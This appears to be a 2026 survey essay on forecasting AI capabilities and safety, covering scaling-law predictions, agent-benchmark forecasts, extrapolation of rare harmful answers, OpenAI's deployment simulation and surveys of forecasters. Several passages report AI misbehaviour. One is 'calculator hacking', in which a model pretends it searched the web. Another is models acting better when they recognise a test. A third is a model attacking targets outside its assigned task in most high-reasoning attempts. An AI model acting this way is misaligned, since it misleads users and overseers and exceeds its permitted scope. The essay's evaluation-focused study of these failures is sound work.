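OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of this method. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It extrapolated from models trained in the same way with 10,000 times less computing power, without using any partial results from GPT-4's run. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

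Loss on private code means little to most people, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. This time it used models trained with 1,000 times less computing power, and it registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The method only works on problems that the small models sometimes solve, because there is no trend to extend if they always fail. The predictions were accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

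Performance on some tasks did not follow a smooth trend. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, so extending that pattern would have predicted a low score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 were real forecasts, made in advance and with a numerical outcome, but outsiders cannot verify most of this. OpenAI chose which predictions to show, published them together with the results, and did not disclose how much computing power GPT-4 used.

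OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It does not appear to have published such predictions for any later model, though it may well have recorded some privately. Sam Altman sounded less confident the same year, when he told the Financial Times that predicting what a model could do was "a fun guessing game" until OpenAI had trained it (quoted in Barnett and Thiergart, *Declare and Justify*, 2024).

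### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the problem to the incorrect answer options on multiple-choice tests. The study covered five families of fairly small models on twelve benchmarks.

Even a scaling law that perfectly predicts the probability a model assigns to the right answer may not predict whether the model answers correctly. On a four-option question, a model that assigns 40% to the right answer will answer correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly, with 20% on each wrong answer, but incorrectly if the whole 60% is on one wrong answer.

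The researchers measured how much this reduces predictability on ARC Challenge, a test of school science. They began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. For about 90% of the questions, this number had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

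Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a Brier score did not solve the problem, because that score also depends on how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers. Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily help either. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes a right-or-wrong mark only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the changes don't reliably cancel out across questions.

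Meta avoided much of this problem when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It predicted the probability that its largest model would assign to correct answers, then converted that into a test score using results from other models, including the older Llama 2 family. Its forecast for ARC Challenge extrapolated across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power and only slightly underestimated the final result. This shows that the wrong-answer problem doesn't always prevent an accurate forecast, though one good forecast on one test doesn't prove that the method works generally.

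### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

Companies now care more about how well models work as agents, using tools to carry out long tasks, than about their scores on multiple-choice tests. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict agents' scores without any developer's private data. They worked at Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and MATS, a research programme.

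They compared six methods by backtesting, fitting each method to older data and checking its forecasts against newer data. Each method based its forecasts on either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two predicted the benchmark score directly, and the other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that to predict the score. One measure was the model's Elo rating, which is calculated from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The other, PC-1, summarised a model's results on several benchmarks in one number.

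The table shows the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct forecast | By way of Elo | By way of PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date predicts its score better than computing power does because the date also reflects improvements in training methods. The comparison is rough, since it uses 38 models and some test periods lasted only two months.

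The researchers then used release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for almost every leading model, to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 87% for agents with the best publicly known set-up and 54% for agents with a simple one. By then, Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 with one attempt at each bug and 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with several parallel attempts. Those scores are 5 to 6 points below the 87% forecast, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtests.

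The forecast for simple set-ups was much too low. The benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal agent listed Opus 4.5 at about 74%, roughly 20 points above the prediction, although that agent was not identical to the researchers' own. Models had become much less dependent on elaborate software around them. The researchers had warned that their method left out models trained to reason at length before answering, so progress might be faster than they predicted.

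They were also too cautious about Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, predicting that the best set-ups would score 66%. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it gave the model ten attempts at each exercise, so the comparison favours the model.

Their forecast of when an agent would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified held up well. They predicted around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027, and in April Anthropic reported about 94% for Claude Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February, after finding flawed problems and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training, so the benchmark may no longer have measured the ability people cared about when the forecast came true.

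One forecast of when AI would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, ranged from August 2025 to May 2033. That range probably reflects the forecasters' uncertainty honestly, but it is so wide that it is compatible with almost any plan a government might make.

### Predicting answers too rare to see in testing

Capability forecasts estimate what a model can do, but safety teams also need to know how often it will do something harmful. A failure that never appears in 1,000 test prompts may appear many times among a billion real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate such risks.

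Their method relies on the fact that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that produces a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 has still revealed something about the risk. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect prompts of the kind the model will receive, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each prompt, measure the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful text.
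3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, for example 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

The double logarithm means that, on the fitted line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions of a third give about 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. The company has predicted a fairly effective attack without seeing one. This example uses only two points. The real method uses ten, but they also come from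 a small part of the test set, so an unusual sample can skew the forecast.

Risk can also build up when no single prompt is especially likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%.

The researchers tested the method on 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. However, the average error across all the worst-prompt forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been much larger. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

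The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The new method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also did better than the bell curve on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers on a test may not reflect how it acts when it has real tools.

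Anthropic simulated the deployments in the study. It generated the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, and the later sets were at most about 1,000 times larger. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and change their approach, so the prompts after release may be worse than the extrapolation predicts. The study shows that the extrapolation often works when only the number of prompts changes, but not whether Anthropic's forecasts match what its customers later experienced.

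### Predicting misbehaviour before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI predicts how often a new model will break rules and checks the prediction against real use. OpenAI had outlined an earlier version of the method in December 2025. Before release, it takes real ChatGPT conversations and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. An AI grader counts how many of the new replies break a rule. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

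The model seems unable to recognise simulated conversations as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of those from ordinary safety and capability tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the forecast less accurate.

The researchers covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They left out business customers, programming through Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the results cover only part of how people use the models.

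Here are five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

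OpenAI's forecast for violent wrongdoing was almost perfect, but its forecast for harassment was much less accurate than an assumption of no change would have been. Weather forecasts are also tested against a no-change assumption, and a forecast that does worse is of little use.

OpenAI's forecasts failed that test overall. The researchers had said in advance that they expected to beat a forecast that simply repeated GPT-5.2's rates. Their forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but not better on average under their chosen scoring rule, which is closely related to the logarithmic score. They point out that many rates barely changed between the two models. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer in eight. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

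The study's best result also calls for caution because it leaves out small changes. OpenAI compared its simulation method with its usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. When a rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in seven. With small changes included, the simulation still looks better, but by a much smaller margin, with 20 of 27 cases correct against 16 for the usual tests.

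The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of the research, reports a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5. But a company deciding whether to release a model can't know which of its 20 forecasts will be so far off.

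The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They tested this by simulating GPT-5.4 again after its release, using real conversations with it. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main suspected difference, and its next few releases should show whether that suspicion was correct.

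### How OpenAI kept the record

OpenAI submitted its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 to a public registry on March 6, before the model came out. It improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, more than a month after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still made without knowing the outcome. OpenAI's June announcement described the GPT-5.4 predictions only as "pre-registered", and the revision wasn't disclosed until the paper came out in July.

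The paper also reports that the original forecasts beat those based on difficult prompts, but by a margin that could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13). The evidence for the April forecasts looked strong (*p* = 0.006) until the team found two mistakes in its data. One had made the difficult-prompt forecasts look worse than they were, and correcting it weakened the result to *p* = 0.047. The other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it weakened OpenAI's case against the "nothing changes" forecast.

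This is some of the best record-keeping that any developer has published. OpenAI fixed the categories, scoring rule and measurement period in advance, reported a failed hypothesis, and corrected errors that had made its method look better than it was. Few of the leaders' predictions in interviews come with even one of these things.

Extending the record has been harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) uses the same general method to make new forecasts, predicting about 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. OpenAI tested many categories with a fairly lenient threshold and did not correct for this, so one of the two changes could be due to chance.

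The card also acknowledges that OpenAI could not fairly compare its published estimates for GPT-5.5, the previous model, with what happened, because it had since changed its simulation too much. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. The improvements were probably worth making, but a company that upgrades its method before every release could go years without scoring a forecast. It could avoid this by keeping the old grader and applying it to a small sample of new conversations, which would cost little.

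OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a forecast for coding agents inside the company. OpenAI had already simulated such agents for GPT-5.5. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors all its internal use of Astra with tools, so it should have the data to check whether the real reduction was close to 53%.

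Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts. When OpenAI replaced its private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An independent group could use WildChat to forecast how any company's next model will behave, but no one could score the forecast unless the company published the real rates.

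### Capability thresholds and incidents

All these forecasts concern numbers that a developer can measure soon afterwards. They show that developers can record and score predictions, but not that developers do so for the events that matter most to governments, such as a model crossing a capability threshold or causing a serious incident.

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Its researchers say a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, for example, would probably never appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, and they cite Anthropic's work on rare behaviour as related. Combining OpenAI's method with Anthropic's seems promising, because OpenAI's has been checked against real use and Anthropic's can estimate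 the frequency of behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

Neither would help much with dangers that old conversations don't contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes giving some staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built better ones. OpenAI also built a new test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which arose from difficult exercises in a hacking benchmark. The test included tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. A measurement like that could support good forecasts from now on, but it came too late to predict the incident.

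*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is one of the few published attempts to predict when models will develop dangerous capabilities. The team tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception, hacking, the ability to spread and sustain themselves, and reasoning about themselves. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when a model would first get high scores on these tests. The median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability.

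The hacking forecast has very probably come true already. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, which is far beyond what the 2024 exercises required. The other capabilities are harder to judge from public information. DeepMind could resolve most of the uncertainty by running the original tests on each new model and publishing the date when one first reached the required score, but it does not appear to have published such a review. Credit or blame for the forecasts' accuracy would belong mainly to the forecasters DeepMind hired. Hiring them was still a good idea, because they had less reason than DeepMind's own staff to bias the dates.

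Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, doubt that this kind of forecasting can be made reliable. In 2024 they wrote that track records for forecasts based on capability tests "do not exist". That claim was too strong even then, given OpenAI's HumanEval predictions, but it fairly described forecasts about dangerous abilities.

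Barnett and Thiergart's main objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concerns warning signs. Developers hope to see a milder ability some time before the dangerous one, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer rested on the same assumption. But the dangerous ability could appear before the next round of tests, or at the same time as the milder one. Better tools around a model can produce a similar jump. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one hacking test, then 71% when researchers gave it better software to work with, so a forecast based on the first result would have badly underestimated a model that already existed.

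This is a good argument against relying on a single forecast to keep people safe, but a weaker one against forecasting at all, since a probability can allow for sudden jumps and a record of misses would show how often they happen. Barnett and Thiergart also worried that models might become dangerous before there had been enough generations to build up a record. They may have been right about hacking. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had not reached its "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Twenty-nine days later, it had early evidence that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a probability in July that its next flagship model would reach that level. Anyone could have scored such a forecast by September.

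## Surveys of AI company staff and outside forecasters

Most AI company staff never make a public prediction, so surveys are the main way to learn what they expect. In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares the views of its staff with those of the American public. Other organisations have asked academics, experienced forecasters and volunteers similar questions, and scored some of the answers.

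### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic polled its staff from August 9 to 12, 2026, and 1,334 answered. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from August 11 to 23 and weighted the results to represent the country. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports the best-known result, that 91% of the staff who answered expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Published accounts don't give the number of employees Anthropic invited, so the response rate is unclear.

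The other answers in this table come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and, for the economy, from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

| Expectation | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level discovery by AI by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI carries out a scientific study on its own by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| Share of their own work AI could do by 2030, on average | 75% | 28% |
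| US unemployment in 2030 | Most expect over 12% | Most workers expect about 8% or less |
| US economic growth in 2030, inferred from answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The economic forecasts will be easy to check because the government publishes unemployment and growth figures. The staff expect enormous changes in both within four years. Unemployment was 4.2% at the time, and the economy had grown by 2.2% the year before.

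The scientific forecasts will be much harder to check. About a quarter of each group thought existing AI could already design, run and publish a study as well as a qualified professional, so respondents would disagree today about whether the 2027 forecast has come true. The news reports also differ on whether AI must make the Nobel-level discovery by 2030 or only be capable of it.

Anthropic has not published a comparison of the staff's answers with what happened, and few of the forecasts can be checked yet. One of the first that can be checked will be about the company's own headcount, which 95% of the staff expected to grow within a year. Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question in September, when 44% of 7,613 adults expected such a discovery, but repeating the question measures changes in opinion, not accuracy.

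The two groups agree about today's AI but disagree about its future. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained the gap, staff should also have rated today's AI more highly. That is reasonable, but access to unreleased models could matter more for predicting next year than for judging products already on sale. Anthropic also presumably attracts people who already expected fast progress, and a single survey can't separate that from what they learned on the job.

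### A share of people is not a probability

The headline 91% is the share of respondents who expect a Nobel-level discovery, not the probability of one. Respondents who put the chance at 55% or at 99% would both say that they expect one.

If everyone who said yes had a probability above 50% in mind, and everyone else had one below 50%, the staff's average probability could be anywhere from 45.5% to 95.5%. It would be near the low end if the 91% who said yes were barely convinced and the rest thought a discovery impossible, and near the high end if the 91% were certain and the rest put the probability just under 50%. The same calculation gives 19.5% to 69.5% for the public. Because the ranges overlap, the published shares don't prove that the staff's average was higher, though it very likely was. If no discovery comes by 2030, the Brier penalty for the staff's average forecast could be anywhere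 from 0.21 to 0.91.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

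Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, pointed out that a predicted vote share is different from a probability. A panelist who is almost certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who guesses 23%. The first panelist may also think "rapid" has almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute corrected the wording within weeks, but summaries with the original wording are still online.

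### Polls about whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic also polls much smaller groups of staff when it assesses a new model. In February 2026, it asked 16 technical employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or after three months of work on the tools around it. Only the second part of the question asks for a forecast, and its deadline is usefully short.

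According to the model's system card, two of the 16 employees at first said the model could already do this, and three more thought it likely within three months. Some of these five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its final count, none of the 16 thought the model qualified.

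Checking the odd answers was sensible, but Anthropic seems to have followed up only with the people whose answers pointed towards stricter safeguards. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds after a conversation. The sample is also very small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, zero out of 16 would be compatible with about 17% of its technical staff thinking the model qualified.

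The three-month forecast period ended in May 2026, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a check of the forecast's accuracy. By then it had a stronger model, so perhaps nobody had spent three months building tools for the old one. No other developer is known for publishing a survey of its employees' forecasts, although companies may run such surveys privately.

### Outside forecasters mostly expected too little

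Outside forecasters have a longer record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, climate and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the results after 38 questions had resolved. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

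| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but their Brier penalty on the Olympiad question was still 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters.

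Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change or that the existing trend would continue. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

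LEAP panelists have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump partly reflects the test's very small size.

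The panel's forecast for METR's task-length measure became outdated almost as quickly. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists predicted what the measure would be at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

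AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that over 1,000 published AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP experts were far more optimistic the following summer, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about a year after the LEAP survey.

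The penalty for that 60% forecast is only 0.16, and it would have been the same if the solution had come in 2039. Todd, a panelist himself, estimated a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which has a penalty of 0.86. He was probably more optimistic about the timing than many panelists who scored better on the 2040 question, which is a good reason to ask about several dates, as LEAP often does.

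Most panelists still expect broader milestones to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, although this may not match any one expert's view. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

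The median Anthropic employee, by contrast, expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. This milestone is narrower, so both groups could be right, but they probably disagree about a great deal.

### A year of forecasts from AI enthusiasts

People who follow AI closely did better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. The survey drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and all the questions were optional. The group was unusually bullish, since half of the respondents expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

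Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
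| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on the test from 2% to 24%. In the summer of 2025, only 23% of LEAP experts thought that AI would master the test by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026.

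The respondents' underestimate of revenue was their most surprising miss, because they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from an outdated baseline for OpenAI, but respondents also underestimated growth. Epoch AI found that combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. A year later, superforecasters on the LEAP panel also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

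Respondents whose median date for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier predicted 2025 about as accurately as those with later dates. One possible reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about how much those scores matter.

AI Digest has repeated the exercise with the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The new survey, which includes questions about how much AI speeds up work, closed on January 25, 2026, and its results should be available early next year. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland says he stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he was in charge of deciding the outcomes and choosing the scoring method. That was a sensible precaution, but he still had a conflict of interest as both judge and entrant.

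### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

*AI 2027* described AI progress month by month, so its writers could check the scenario against events long before its final date. Their follow-up, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), calculates how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario. For example, they had expected the leading AI company to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure progress was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

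The team put the overall pace at about 65% of their scenario's. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven concerned computing power, so the team grouped similar predictions first. Grouping made their scenario look less accurate, which is some evidence that they didn't choose the method to flatter themselves.

Other grades depended on what the team counted as the prediction. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. A strict scorer should use the published curve, since that is what readers saw. AI's effect on the speed of research also received a low grade. According to a comment quoted by Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the team had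 lowered its estimate of the effect in early 2025, not because growth since then had been so slow.

The team had found that its scenario ran too fast, but its next big error was to underestimate the pace of progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the factor was about 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. If they are right, the penalty for that forecast is at least 0.92. METR's estimate is uncertain, though, and the true factor could be lower.

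The team changed its views accordingly. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, the whole team expected this to happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The team publishes each revision with its date, so outsiders will be able to score the August and November forecasts separately.

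### Do company staff forecast better than outsiders?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI company employees forecast more accurately than outsiders. The AI Digest results compare people with short and long timelines, but not AI company employees with everyone else. The 2022 tournament compares superforecasters with experts, who may or may not have worked for AI developers.

LEAP comes closest, but it has few insiders. At launch, 76 of its experts worked in the AI industry, only 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute compared the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when about 20 would be expected by chance. This is some evidence that people in the industry are not always more optimistic, but most of the industry group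 worked outside those five companies. With only 20 people from the five companies, a yes-or-no answer has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the survey could miss even a large gap between their views and those of other experts.

The comparison also covers what the groups predicted, not how accurate they were. The institute has promised to compare the accuracy of different kinds of experts as questions resolve, but does not appear to have published the results yet.

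*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), another of the institute's studies, surveyed AI company employees as a separate group, alongside economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the same title, the average AI expert gave a 62% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, compared with 61% for economists, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters. "AI experts" there seems to combine the company employees with the policy researchers, so the employees' own view could be quite different. The economic forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so no one can score them for years.

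Todd argues that AI company leaders have recently had the best forecasting record. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers should have expected anything leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

These errors are in a direction consistent with the tournament and LEAP results, but Todd's ranking is not a proper score because the leaders didn't answer the same questions as the other groups, they rarely gave probabilities, and Todd chose which statements to compare after seeing what happened. His comparison also favours insiders by concentrating on AI's abilities. Most outside forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

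Labour market forecasts may provide a better test. Most of Anthropic's staff expect US unemployment above 12% in 2030, while the median LEAP expert in 2025 expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by then. Both forecasts could come true if the job losses were mostly in manual work, but most people at Anthropic don't seem to expect that.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

People choose to take part in these surveys, and some later drop out. LEAP had about 400 experts and superforecasters at launch, and 264 of them answered both its first wave and its eighth. If the people who stay are more interested in AI than those who leave, a change in the panel's median forecast could partly reflect a change in its membership. The institute avoids this problem in its own comparison of the two waves by including only people who answered both.

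There are also fewer independent results than questions. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are closely correlated, so someone who correctly guessed that reasoning models would improve quickly could do well on all five.

The larger gap is in safety. The AI Digest survey is unusual because it asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during 2025:

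| Area and change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |

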